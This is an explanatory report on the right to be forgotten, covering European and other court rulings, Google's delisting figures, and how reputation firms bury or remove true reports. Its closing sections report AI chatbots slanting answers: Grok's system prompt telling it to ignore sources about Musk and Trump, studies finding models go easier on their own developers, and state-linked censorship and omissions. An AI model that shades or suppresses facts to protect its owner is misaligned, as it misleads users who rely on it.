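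In 2010 G., a doctor, asked the newspaper's owners three times to remove the article or his name, because he feared losing patients or his job. They refused, but they asked Google to delist the page and, according to the publisher, got no response. G. then sued the publisher, Patrick Hurbain. The Belgian courts ordered Hurbain to replace G.'s name with the letter X and pay G. one euro.

Hurbain complained that this violated his freedom of expression. The ECtHR's Grand Chamber, the panel of seventeen judges that hears its most important cases, set out seven criteria for requests to alter an article in an online archive. It found that the Belgian courts had weighed the matter in line with them:

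1. The nature of the information: the article reported facts that led to a conviction. The accident was tragic, but the judges did not think its seriousness placed it among the offences whose significance time leaves unaltered.
2. The time elapsed since the events and since publication: sixteen years had passed between the article and G.'s first request.
3. The contemporary interest of the information: his name added nothing to the public debate on road safety, and the accident had no historical significance.
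4. Whether the person is well known, and the person's conduct since: G. held no public office and had stayed away from the media. Being a doctor did not justify naming him twenty years later.
5. The harm from continued availability: the article gave him a "virtual criminal record" which patients and colleagues could easily find.
6. How accessible the archive is: anyone could read the article free of charge.
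7. The effect on freedom of expression and the press: only the name disappeared, the paper edition remained intact, and the newspaper had managed the change without difficulty.

The European Court of Human Rights held, by 12 votes to 5, that the Belgian order did not violate Article 10. The court had never before upheld an order to remove or alter a lawful article in a news archive.

The fourth criterion fits badly with the regulators' approach. The Working Party thought that members of the regulated professions, which include medicine, usually have a role in public life. The ECtHR agreed with the Belgian courts that a doctor unknown to the general public does not count as well known. The two positions are compatible if the test is whether the information bears on the person's role.

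The majority tried to limit the ruling. National courts must start from the principle that press archives should, as a rule, stay authentic, reliable and complete. A person who wants a publisher to alter an article has to show serious harm, whereas someone who asks a search company for delisting need not show any. Rehabilitation alone is not enough. Courts must also choose the measure that suits the person's legitimate aim and restricts the press least. The options include moving the page lower in search results, delisting it, adding a note, and de-indexing it.

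The Belgian courts did not really do this last part. G.'s main worry was that the article came up in searches for his name, and delisting or de-indexing would have addressed that without changing the text. The majority excused the courts because Belgian procedure confined them to what the parties had asked for. G. had asked mainly for anonymisation, and Hurbain had opposed de-indexing.

### The dissent and the press's objections

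Judge Ranzoni wrote the dissent, joined by Judges Kūris, Grozev, Eicke and Schembri Orland. They thought that when someone asks for a change to a lawful article in an archive, a court should ask whether there is a pressing social need for the change and whether the measure is strictly proportionate. They objected to the majority's approach of balancing two rights of equal standing. They also thought most people's trouble comes from search engines, so claimants should go to the search engines first.

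They also disagreed about time. A report about an obscure person may become important if that person later comes to public attention, so the passage of time should not count for much in deciding whether to alter an archive. If G. later became health minister, a search company could easily reverse a delisting, but *Le Soir*'s lawyer told the judges that the newspaper had also removed the name from its non-public "master" archive. A reporter would then have to find the paper edition. The majority relied on that edition surviving, and the dissenters replied that print archives will gradually disappear and that many newspapers already exist only online.

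The dissenters also worried that newspapers expecting demands for changes might cover events more cautiously and might agree to requests to avoid the cost of a trial. ARTICLE 19, which represented sixteen organisations in the case, made the same point. These organisations wanted courts to presume that archives should stay intact, and to order changes only for substantial harm that goes beyond embarrassment or discomfort. They considered delisting and de-indexing unjustified in principle, but preferable to anonymisation because the article stays whole.

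Judge Krenc, who voted with the majority, answered some of these objections in a separate opinion. Publishers need to act only when someone makes a specific request and shows serious harm, so the ruling does not oblige them to go through their archives removing names. He could not see how replacing one name with an X had seriously harmed *Le Soir*. He also doubted that a newspaper can hold a personal right "to remember" on behalf of a whole community. And he noted that *Le Soir* had since closed its archive to non-subscribers, which weakens arguments based on public access to the record.

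Krenc is persuasive about the harm in this case, but the dissenters seem to have the better argument about the remedy. National practice supports them. The ECtHR's survey of 33 European countries found twelve where courts or authorities had dealt with requests to alter or remove personal data on news sites, and only four where they had ever granted one. On the only two occasions when they ordered changes to data about a prosecution or conviction, the person had been acquitted or the information was false. G., by contrast, had been convicted, and the article about his accident was accurate.

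Several other high courts have found solutions that leave the text unchanged. In 2018 the Spanish Constitutional Court ruled on a 1985 *El País* report about the detention of two people for drug trafficking. It ordered the newspaper to stop its own site search from returning the article for their names, but refused anonymisation as unnecessary, since readers could still find the report by subject or date. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar approach in 2019, in the case of a man convicted of murder in 1982 and named in three *Der Spiegel* articles. It held that the law must give people a chance to leave their past behind, but that nobody has a right to filter public information to match their self-image. It said courts should look for a middle way between deleting a name and leaving it findable by everyone.

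France's Court of Cassation was less sympathetic in 2016, when it refused to order *Les Echos* to take two traders' names out of an archived article. The financial regulator had penalised the traders, and the Conseil d'État later reduced the penalty to a reprimand. The Court of Cassation held that an order to remove the information or restrict access to it would exceed the permissible limits on press freedom.

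### Courts that narrow or reject the right

Outside Europe, some countries' highest courts have given the passage of time much less weight. The claimant in *Denegri v Google* (2022) was Natalia Denegri, a television personality whom Argentines knew from the Cóppola affair, a 1990s drugs case against footballer Diego Maradona's agent that ended with the conviction of the judge who had run the investigation. More than twenty years later, she asked Google to delist old television clips of her, and lower courts granted part of her claim, covering scenes such as on-air quarrels.

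Argentina's Supreme Court reversed those decisions unanimously. It reasoned that the clips were true and lawful, that they concerned a public figure and a matter of public interest, and that the passage of time alone does not end that interest. In its view, blocking lawful content is an extreme measure, and a judge's opinion that a clip is trivial or in poor taste does not justify it. Denegri was not asking anyone to hide a crime of her own, so if fame and a connection with a public scandal were enough to defeat her claim, a similar claim by an official convicted of corruption would probably fail too.

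Brazil's Supreme Federal Court went further in 2021. The family of Aída Curi, a young woman murdered in Rio de Janeiro in 1958, had sought compensation for a 2004 television programme that re-enacted the killing. The judges rejected the claim by 9 votes to 1. They declared the Brazilian Constitution incompatible with a right to be forgotten, which they defined as a power to stop the media from spreading true, lawfully obtained facts because time has passed. Courts can still deal with abuses of free expression case by case, for example where a report violates someone's honour or privacy. The ruling denied the right even to a victim's relatives, who had done nothing wrong and held no public position, so a politician embarrassed by old reports will not have it either. However, the case concerned a broadcast rather than search results, so it is a weaker guide to delisting.

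In the United States, the First Amendment makes such claims hard to win. The Supreme Court held in *Cox Broadcasting v Cohn* (1975) that a state may not penalise the press for accurately publishing a name from public court records. *Smith v Daily Mail* (1979) extended the protection to other lawfully obtained, true information on matters of public significance, unless the state has a need "of the highest order".

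California once had an exception that resembled the European right. In 1971 its Supreme Court let a reformed truck hijacker sue a magazine that had named him eleven years after his crime. The court abandoned that position in *Gates v Discovery Communications* (2004). A documentary had told the story of a man who served a prison sentence for helping to cover up a murder and then lived lawfully. The court held that he could not sue over facts the programme had taken from public court records.

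Laws that clear a person's record do not change this. In *Martin v Hearst* (2015), a woman whose charges had been dropped sued news organisations that had left reports of her arrest online. Connecticut law treats a person in her position as never having been arrested. A federal appeals court held that the law affects how the state treats her but cannot make a true report false. An American in Morvay's position would therefore have no useful claim against the newspaper, whether or not she still held office.

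On 29 May 2026, the Delhi High Court upheld the right to be forgotten in a group of cases and ordered search companies to stop showing certain court records in searches for people's names, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delhi High Court upheld right to be forgotten* (2026).

### When public role and time conflict

European judges still weigh each case on its own facts. *European Courts and the right to be forgotten*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, reports that the June 2026 edition of the European joint factsheet lists the public interest, the person's social role and the time elapsed among the factors. There is little case law on politicians. The August 2025 edition, by the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, includes no claim by a politician later than *GC and Others*, in which the Court of Justice of the EU left the outcome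 to the French court.

A claimant's public role and the passage of time often favour the same outcome, as they did for G. The two conflict when a long time has passed but the claimant is still known or still does similar work. NT1, the two men in *M.L. and W.W.* and Denegri were all in that position, and all of them lost. None of these rulings settles the case of a former official who has left public life for good. Of the claimants who won, NT2 comes closest, since the judge let him leave his old offence behind once he had moved to other work, but he never held power over the public.

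| Case | Public role | Time elapsed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GC and Others*, CJEU | One of eight factors | One of eight factors | No ranking between them; if the link stays, the current legal position must come first |
| NT1, England | Still in business | About 20 years, conviction spent | Role prevailed over time; links stayed |
| NT2, England | Business in a different field | About 15 years, conviction spent | Both favoured him; Google had to delist |
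| *M.L. and W.W.*, ECtHR | Known through the crime, the trial and their own contact with the press | About 14 years from conviction to request | Fame prevailed over time; names stayed |
| *Hurbain*, ECtHR | Doctor, unknown to the general public | 16 years from article to request | Both favoured him; newspaper had to remove the name |
| *Denegri*, Argentina | Television personality | More than 20 years | Fame and public interest prevailed over time; links stayed |
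| Curi family, Brazil | None | 46 years from murder to broadcast | Time gave no right, even to private people |
| First Amendment cases, United States | Rarely decisive if the facts come from public records | Almost no weight | True reports stay, whoever the person is |

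## What has Google done when politicians and other public figures asked?

Google decides most requests to be forgotten without a judge's involvement. Between May 2014 and May 2019, about 500,000 requesters asked it to delist 3.2 million URLs. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analyses the decisions of Google's reviewers. All twenty authors listed Google as their affiliation, so they could use records that nobody outside the company has seen, but they also had a reason to want the decisions to look sensible.

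### How Google reviews a request

A requester fills in a web form with proof of identity, the exact URLs, the searches that lead to them, and a short comment on how the pages relate to the person. In the years that Bertram and colleagues studied, at least one human reviewer read every request, and Google did not automate any part of the decision. Reviewers weighed four criteria:

- Validity: does the request give exact URLs, and does the person have a connection to a European country?
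- Identity: is the person who they claim to be, and are they a minor, a professional, a politician or another public figure?
- Content: how private is the information, did the person agree to its publication, and would customers or the general public have a use for it?
- Source: did a government, a news site, a blog or a forum publish it? A government page may reflect an official decision to inform the public.

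This list does not include the passage of time, which European courts nearly always consider, although Google says it takes age into account when the page concerns a crime. In the first two months, a decision took a median of 85 days because reviewers were still working out what counted as irrelevant or excessive. From 2017, the median was six days.

If Google grants a request, it removes the page from results for the requester's name on its European sites, and on all its sites for users in the requester's country. A user elsewhere can still find the page by searching for the name on a non-European version of Google.

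For a long time outsiders knew little about who was making these requests. In 2015 the *Guardian* found records of requests in the source code of old versions of Google's transparency report website. Fortune (2015) reported that more than 95 percent of over 220,000 requests came from people who were not criminals, politicians or public figures. In January 2016 reviewers began labelling each URL by the kind of requester, site and content, and Google later announced in *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report* that it would publish figures based on these labels.

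The process has changed since the 2019 study. Google now says an automated system sorts incoming requests and can decide the straightforward ones. Staff or outside contractors handle the rest and pass difficult cases to senior staff and lawyers. Google does not say whether a person always reviews a politician's request.

### How often officials succeeded

The study's figures on requesters cover URLs that Google labelled between January 2016 and May 2019. The last column is the number of URLs multiplied by the delisting rate.

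| Requester | URLs requested | Share delisted | URLs delisted, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 104,976 | 77.2% | 81,000 |
| Private individuals | 1,582,249 | 46.5% | 736,000 |
| Public figures outside government | 74,602 | 37.7% | 28,100 |
| Officials and politicians, current or former | 65,933 | 13.2% | 8,700 |

Google refused to delist about seven of every eight URLs that officials and politicians submitted. Celebrities and other public figures succeeded almost as often as private individuals, so Google seems to have given much more weight to public office than to fame. Argentina's Supreme Court, by contrast, counted Natalia Denegri's fame as a television personality against her.

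The rates also differed by what was on the page:

| Content | URLs requested | Share delisted | URLs delisted, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% | 57,500 |
| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% | 22,500 |
| Political | 48,784 | 3.4% | 1,700 |

The "political" label covers criticism of what the requester did in politics or government, and information about their platform. Reviewers gave each URL only one content label, so they would probably have labeled a report of Edda Morvay's bribery conviction as professional wrongdoing, because the crime was in a professional role. The very low rate for political pages is therefore little evidence of what happens to reports of politicians' crimes.

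Google was much more willing to delist reports of crimes in general than reports of crimes at work. This fits the idea that wrongdoing matters more when it relates to the person's role. But the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, such as how long ago the events took place, and Bertram and colleagues did not control for such differences.

### What were the 8,700 URLs?

Even at a rate of 13.2 percent, Google delisted about seven URLs a day for current and former officials. How concerning this is depends on what the pages contained, but the study has no table that breaks down content by type of requester.

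Google delisted only about 1,700 political URLs for all requesters, so most of the 8,700 URLs it delisted for officials were probably of other kinds. They may have included pages showing home addresses, which Google almost always delists, and pages that turned out not to mention the person's name, which it always delists. They may also have included reports of fraud. In the total, a page with a councillor's old phone number counts the same as a report of a minister's conviction.

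The label "crime", like "professional wrongdoing", covers acquittals and exonerations as well as convictions, so it doesn't establish guilt. Google's current definition also includes pages about witnesses and victims.

The requester figures also differ from the content figures because they include URLs that people filed incorrectly. About a quarter of requests since 2016 failed because of such a mistake, such as giving facebook.com instead of the address of a particular profile. The published rates for officials and private individuals therefore understate how often Google granted valid requests. If officials made mistakes as often as everyone else, Google delisted about 18 percent of the URLs they filed correctly, compared with about 63 percent for private individuals.

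Even this correction is rough. Leaving out the misfiled URLs should not change the number of delistings, because Google refused to delist them. But the rates in the requester table imply about 856,000 delisted URLs, while those in the content table imply about 767,000. Bertram and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any calculation that combines the two tables, including the guess above about political pages.

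Nobody outside Google has been able to check the labels or the decisions behind them. According to the study, the URLs and the reasons for each verdict cannot be published because this could expose the people who asked. That is a fair point, but it means readers have to trust Google's own account of how well it balances the two interests. In December 2019, the month after the study appeared, Google found an error in its public totals and removed 65,063 URLs and 4,056 requests from them, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*. The error was small, about 2 percent of the study's total, but outsiders could not easily have caught it.

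The closest thing to independent evidence is a smaller study by Xue and colleagues, which Bertram and colleagues summarise. Xue's team examined 283 URLs that media outlets had publicly identified as delisted, and found that 221 concerned sexual assault, murder, terrorism or other crimes. This sample is not typical, because editors had reason to publicise the delistings that annoyed them most. It also does not show who requested the delistings, and some requesters may have been victims or witnesses.

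### Reasons Google gave in published cases

Google publishes short anonymous accounts of some requests. Because Google chooses which ones to publish, they are better evidence of its reasons than of how it usually decides. *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* describes a politician who asked Google to delist 11 news articles and blog posts from 2012. They reported on the politician's allegedly illegal professional practice, and some also mentioned the politician's sexual orientation, which the politician had already made public in a book. Google refused to delist any of them, citing the politician's current role in the public sphere.

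The result seems defensible, but the stated reason is too broad because it would apply equally to a page about the politician's health. A better reason for keeping the passages about sexual orientation is that the politician had published the fact. A better reason for keeping the allegations is that they concerned professional conduct, though Google would then have to consider whether anyone had confirmed them.

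In another case from the 2019 study, a prominent former politician asked Google to delist a Wikipedia page describing a conviction that the politician said was spent. Google tends to favour delisting spent convictions, but it refused because of the person's public role and the strong public interest in the conviction. So leaving office was not enough by itself to get the page delisted. The account omits the offence and how many years had passed since the politician left office, the details someone in Morvay's position would most want to know.

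Google was more willing to delist pages about a student. The Austrian data protection authority asked it to delist 12 URLs about prohibited nationalist lyrics on an invitation to a fraternity event. Prosecutors had brought proceedings against the student and later dropped them. Google delisted all 12 because the person was a student at the time and not politically active. Its published process does not include checking whether the student later enters politics.

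### Heavy requesters and a forged acquittal

The thousand requesters who used the right most, 0.2 percent of the total, submitted 16.3 percent of all URLs over the five years and obtained 23.4 percent of all delistings. Most of these requesters were law firms and reputation agencies. One submitted 8,222 URLs.

These shares imply that Google granted about 64 percent of the URLs from the top thousand and about 41 percent of everyone else's. Professionals probably make fewer mistakes on the form and know which pages are worth submitting, so the gap does not show that Google favours them. Still, people who can pay for help seem to benefit more from the right to be forgotten, and officials and executives are more likely to be able to pay. Bertram and colleagues do not say how reviewers labelled a politician whose law firm filed the request, so the 65,933 URLs may leave out some politicians' requests.

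Google's reviewers depend heavily on what requesters tell them. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents that appeared to confirm a court had acquitted him, and reviewers delisted 150 URLs. He later asked them to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. The reviewers then examined his earlier documents, concluded that they were forged, and restored all 150 URLs.

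Google discovered this fraud after the man drew attention to it. If he had stopped after the first request, the pages might still be missing. Reviewers caught a false claim in another case. Someone with two convictions for domestic violence told Google that the first was spent and claimed that all the pages were about it. Reviewers noticed that some were about the second conviction, which was not spent, and refused the request.

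### Who reviews Google's decisions?

People whose requests Google refuses can complain to their national data protection authority or go to court, but few did in the early months. Rzeczpospolita's *Prawo do zapomnienia* (2014) reported that by December 2014 Google had received 4,770 requests from Poland and the Polish regulator had received 14 complaints about Google, or about one for every 340 requests. Some people may have accepted Google's reasons, but others may not have known they could complain or may not have wanted to explain the matter to another office.

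The Data Protection Commission's *Delisting request made to internet search engine* describes one such complaint to Ireland's regulator. The search engine, which the regulator does not name, had refused to delist pages about a person's business conduct. The person called the pages defamatory but had not sued the publishers. While the complaint was pending, the search engine delisted the pages in Ireland only and the website's operator took them down, but the person still wanted delisting across Europe. The regulator dismissed the complaint because the person was still working in the same field, and because most of the disputed content was a blog post and comments that readers would recognise as opinion.

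The English court reasoned similarly about NT1, though its ruling for NT2 shows that outside review has gone against Google at least once.

Complaints from requesters can correct only wrongful refusals. If Google wrongly delists an article about a politician's fraud conviction, the politician will not complain, and voters will not know that anything is missing. Only the website's owner might object. Google notifies owners where possible when it delists one of their pages, and they can ask for a second review. But to protect requesters, Google does not share their personal data. A newspaper whose article names six people has to guess which of them asked, and can hardly explain why the public needs to find the article under that person's name.

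### The Milan order and the latest figures

In October 2026, a court in Milan found that Google's overly standardised, automated replies to removal requests did not adequately comply with the GDPR's articles on erasure and the right to object, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, which relies on the news agency Ansa. Members of Algopolio, a digital rights association, had asked for an order against Google's procedure as a whole, rather than a decision about one person's links.

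The order gave Google until 15 November to let requesters attach supporting documents and to give anyone it refuses an understandable reason specific to their case (D'Enrico, 2026, *Diritto all'oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*). The penalty for delay is €20,000 a day. Google announced that it would appeal. A spokesperson said that dedicated teams examine each case meticulously and that the process is rigorous and fair (Sky TG24, 2026, *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google*). The claim that teams examine each case is hard to reconcile with Google's own description of software that can decide simple requests.

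When Google refuses a politician's request, the order requires it to give a specific reason, so it has to decide whether it is relying on the office, the offence or the continuing public interest. The politician can then contest that reason before a regulator. Google can grant a request without explaining itself to anyone, so the order makes refusing more work than granting. Documents also help forgers as well as honest requesters, and the more of them Google receives, the more it has to verify.

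The extra work could be considerable. From January to mid-October 2026 Google received 246,600 requests covering 729,000 URLs, according to transparency report figures cited in Rzeczpospolita's *„Efekt Brzoski” działa. Polacy coraz częściej żądają wymazania z Google* (2026). That is about 77,000 URLs a month, up from an average of 47,000 between 2015 and 2019. Private individuals still make more than 90 percent of requests. An analyst at a reputation-protection firm told the newspaper that Google had granted fewer than half of Polish requests in August and more than 60 percent in September. He attributed the rise to a change in Google's attitude, but it could equally reflect a change in the requests, since a campaign against deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements had prompted many Poles to apply.

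These figures don't show whether Google still refuses officials as often as it did before 2019, when people reviewed every request. Even when Google refuses a request, the page can become hard to find. Bertram and colleagues found that a popular Italian news site had itself de-indexed about a fifth of the URLs that people had asked Google to delist, including some articles that Google had refused to delist because of the public interest. They could not establish why the site had done this.

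## How do powerful people get true reports removed or buried?

When someone asks Google to delist a page, Google at least has to weigh that person's rights against the public's interest in the page. A person can avoid that weighing by wearing down the publisher, sending a false copyright claim or burying the page under flattering pages. The owner of an AI system, or the state that regulates it, can make the system leave out information.

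### Publishers that hide their own pages

The Italian news site that hid articles Google had refused to delist used robots.txt, a common website file that lists addresses for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, to ignore. The site blocked a fifth of its requested URLs. Bertram and colleagues did not name it, but if it was one of the three Italian sites among the ten news outlets that drew the most requests, that fifth would be roughly 500 to 740 pages over five years. Unlike a delisting, which applies mostly in Europe, a block works worldwide.

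The site may have had good reasons for these blocks. A court may have ordered some of them, and the European Court of Human Rights counted de-indexing among the milder remedies in *Hurbain*. But cost is another plausible explanation. A third of the URLs that Italian requesters asked Google to delist were news pages, about three times the share in Germany, and Italian newspapers more often name the people in crime reports. A publisher facing hundreds of demands, as PrimaDaNoi did before it closed, can settle each one by adding a line to a file, and readers would have no way of knowing.

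When a newspaper uses robots.txt to hide an article from crawlers, and the developer of an AI assistant obeys it, the article will not enter the next training set and the assistant will not fetch it, even if nobody sends the developer a request. The developer should therefore not let the assistant say that Edda Morvay has a clean record just because a search found nothing. If Morvay then asks the developer to suppress her bribery conviction because even the newspaper has hidden the report, the developer should ask the newspaper why it did so. A court order would support her request, but the newspaper's wish to stop receiving lawyers' letters would not.

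### False copyright claims

In January 2018 Daniel Sánchez, a reporter at the small Mexican news outlet Página 66, used audit records to report that a video surveillance company hired by the governor of Campeche had links to cases of corruption and tax fraud. About two years later he received an email, signed by the "Compliance Department" of the European Union, claiming that the article violated the GDPR. A press freedom group advised him to keep the article up, and he refused to remove it.

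The campaign was the work of Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm, according to Rueckert (2023), in *The Gravediggers*, which draws on nearly 50,000 internal documents leaked to the journalism network Forbidden Stories. The founder of the surveillance company's parent group had hired the firm in April 2019. He asked it to remove 13 articles and paid more than €12,000. After the email failed, the campaign continued as follows:

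1. Someone copied the article onto another website, with a false author and an earlier date.
2. Someone sent Página 66's web host a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law on online copyright, claiming that Sánchez had stolen the text.
3. The host, which can face a lawsuit if it leaves stolen material online, told Sánchez to remove the article or lose the whole site.
4. Sánchez appealed to the host without success. Contesting the claim formally could have meant appearing in a court in Arizona, which he could not afford, so he removed the article.

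The host only had to consider who had written the text first, not whether the report was true or whether people in Campeche needed it. This makes a false copyright claim useful to anyone whose erasure request would fail under Article 17 of the GDPR, including companies, which the GDPR does not protect. Companies asked Google to delist 40,575 URLs between 2016 and 2019, and Google refused every time.

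The files list about 1,500 current and former clients. They include a doctor with a homicide conviction who reportedly ran a torture centre during Chile's dictatorship, and former bank officials accused of laundering money for corrupt Venezuelan officials. A Mexican union leader paid €110,000 and asked for the removal of roughly 300 articles, about €370 each. Other clients had better claims. One was a pilot accused of working with drug cartels, against whom the authorities later dropped all charges. After *GC and Others*, a search company would have had to consider that outcome, so he might have got help legally. Eliminalia declined to comment, and its lawyers said most of the journalists' questions were partial and concerned business secrets. OCCRP's *Eliminalia* also reports that the firm changed its name to iData Protection shortly before the investigation appeared.

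False notices are not limited to one firm or one country. Eliminalia's targets included the news sites Maka Angola and The Elephant, according to Qurium (2023), a Swedish nonprofit that hosts both. Much of the other evidence comes from Lumen, a Harvard database of more than 25 million takedown requests. Rueckert reports that Lumen researcher Shreya Tewari found over 300 articles that false copyright claims had removed. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes a notice against one of the British think tank's own articles, which cited a supposed original dated 19 days earlier. A search of Lumen for the notice's odd phrase "completely infringing" found 180 notices with identical text from fake companies called "Media Corporation". The search would have missed notices with different wording, so the true number is probably higher.

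Google told Forbidden Stories that it uses automated and human review to detect abuse, and that sites can ask it to look again. AI developers will need a similar process, but they can also rely on the fact that copyright protects an author's wording and not the facts. A valid claim over the newspaper's report of Morvay's trial might oblige a developer to stop its assistant from reproducing the article, but not from stating that a court convicted her. If someone uses a copyright notice to demand silence about the conviction, the developer should treat it as a privacy request, which means requiring proof of identity and weighing the interests involved. It should also check the dates against an independent web archive and tell the publisher, who is best placed to spot a fake. The forged acquittal that deceived Google's reviewers suggests that developers should verify court documents too.

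### Removing the reports of a removal

*Google Spain redux*, an analysis by the British law firm Kingsley Napley, explains how Google's notices to website owners about delisted pages can undo a delisting. A newspaper works out who requested the delisting and publishes a story about it that repeats the old information. The new story then appears in searches for the person's name, and the person asks Google to delist that too.

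In 2015 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, ordered Google to remove nine search results about a person with an old conviction. Google had delisted the original reports but refused to delist these newer results, arguing that they were relevant to journalism about the right to be forgotten. According to a legal summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the ICO accepted that delisting was a matter of public interest, but not that the public needed to know who had asked for it. The regulator also said that people could still find the stories through other searches, as reported in Wired-Gov's *ICO orders removal of Google search results*. The ICO had received 120 complaints about delisting in the previous year, according to an analysis on an LSE blog, and this seemed to be the only one in which Google's refusal led to such an order.

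The decision seems correct for a private person, because the right would be worthless if every successful request produced a fresh article under the same name. But the same reasoning can help someone hide how they use the right. *Once Again, Thomas Goolnik Gets Google To Forget Our Tag*, from the technology news site Techdirt, describes a man who had legal trouble about twenty years earlier. Techdirt wrote about his requests to Google, and Google then delisted the page collecting those articles, more than once. Each time, Techdirt wrote about him again. It is hard to judge whether Google was wrong, because Techdirt is a party to the dispute and Google does not explain such decisions publicly. Techdirt's best argument is that the later articles are about what Goolnik did recently.

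That argument is stronger when the requester has power. Suppose Google delists coverage of Morvay's verdict while she is running her garden centre, and a local paper reports the delisting. The new article adds little beyond the verdict, so the ICO's reasoning applies. But if she makes the request a month before announcing that she will run for mayor, the request is itself recent conduct that concerns voters. A developer should therefore consider a request to suppress the article about the delisting separately, even if it granted the first request. It also has to consider how visible a removal is, because an obvious gap can attract attention, as happened when users noticed that ChatGPT would not write certain names.

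### Burying a report under favourable pages

People can also bury a report by making other pages rank above it in search results. Rueckert reports that Qurium identified 622 websites, with names such as London Uncensored and Taiwan Times, that Eliminalia appeared to use for this. They carried 3,350 articles naming clients, usually favourably, among material copied from real news outlets. In a 2019 email, an Eliminalia employee offered to publish articles about an invented person with the client's name and a distinguished career. He expected them to reach the top of the results for that name.

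In July 2022, someone flooded a student message board at a Massachusetts college to raise the search rankings of a network of fake news sites. A guest account posted 7,000 comments within hours and more than 2 million links in all. The links seemed to lead to sites such as Stanford's or NASA's but sent visitors to the fake news sites. A search engine that counts links as a sign of importance might then rank those sites higher.

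For a while, the search results favored the clients. The top results for a Spanish police officer whom a detainee had accused of torture were articles about his new poetry collection. Google disputes that links of this kind guarantee a better ranking. Nobody compared results for similar names with and without the fake pages, so the evidence consists of striking examples and doesn't show how often the method works.

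The same pages could reach chatbots, either in their training data or when an assistant searches the web. The best independent evidence that volume can shift a model's answers concerns governments. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that state-controlled media appear in training data and can make models describe more favourably the leaders those media promote. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A larger share of state media in the Chinese training text could explain this difference, but so could censorship that removed critical text from the Chinese web.

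A reputation firm cannot publish as much as a state can, but it may not need to if little else has been written about its client. Staufer found that models memorise more about people with a larger presence online, so a few hundred fake articles would probably have little effect on what a model says about a prime minister. They could have much more effect for a retired official whose name appears on only a dozen genuine pages.

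The main lesson for developers is to count independent sources rather than pages, because hundreds of sites with one owner are one source. An invented person with the same name is a particular danger for assistants, because an assistant that writes a single answer may merge the two people or describe only the invented one. If a requester submits admiring articles as evidence that he has changed, the developer should check who published them.

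### When the owner of the system is the subject

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of each conversation. It told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. Euronews (2025) confirmed that the instruction was gone. Grok then named Musk when users asked who spread the most disinformation on X.

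The instruction concerned allegations, but its wording would have excluded court rulings as well as anonymous posts. It also didn't always work. In one conversation that Euronews describes, Grok called Musk "a notable contender" for the title while the instruction was in force. An instruction about sources limits what an assistant retrieves but doesn't change the model's weights.

Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the system working, because xAI lets users read its prompts. He has a point, since users might otherwise never have learned of the instruction. But if a developer trained the same preference into a model's weights, there would be no written instruction to find, and researchers would have to look for a pattern across many answers.

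In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models favour the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven developers 206 negative news stories about those developers, using 25 differently worded prompts, and scored how favourably each model discussed each story. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own maker than on the others. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The estimate for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean a model that always excuses its maker and always condemns the other developers. In the most extreme Grok example, the story concerned reports that Grok consulted Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza, and Grok advised the user to change nothing.

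The experiment gave the models the story, so it does not show whether they would leave it out when answering an open question. The cause is also unclear. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar bias and describes it as probably unintended. It suggests that the bias may be a side effect of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which mentions Claude's importance to the company's commercial success. OpenAI's equivalent document rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in its own right.

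A developer is therefore a poor judge of removal requests from its own chief executive or a major investor. An outside reviewer should decide such requests. It would also help to require a second person's approval and a written reason for any instruction that names a living person, and to publish those instructions, as xAI did.

### When the state sets the limits

China requires providers of public AI services to prevent content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability, and to pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent, while the models from outside China refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much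 smaller for 30 less sensitive topics, so a general difference in quality probably doesn't explain it, though the study could not prove that regulation was the cause.

Some wrong answers were more misleading than a refusal, because a user who reads a confident false answer may not look elsewhere. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

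Silence about a leader's crimes is harder to measure because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They counted an omission when a model left out a crime that at least 80 percent of the models' descriptions mentioned. Their main findings were:

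- The two Russian models refused most often when the person was born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.
- Baidu's model rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted things about them.
- Gemini, with Google's default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.
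- GPT-4o left out a widely mentioned crime for 9 percent of the 310 figures from developed countries outside the United States for whom there was such agreement.

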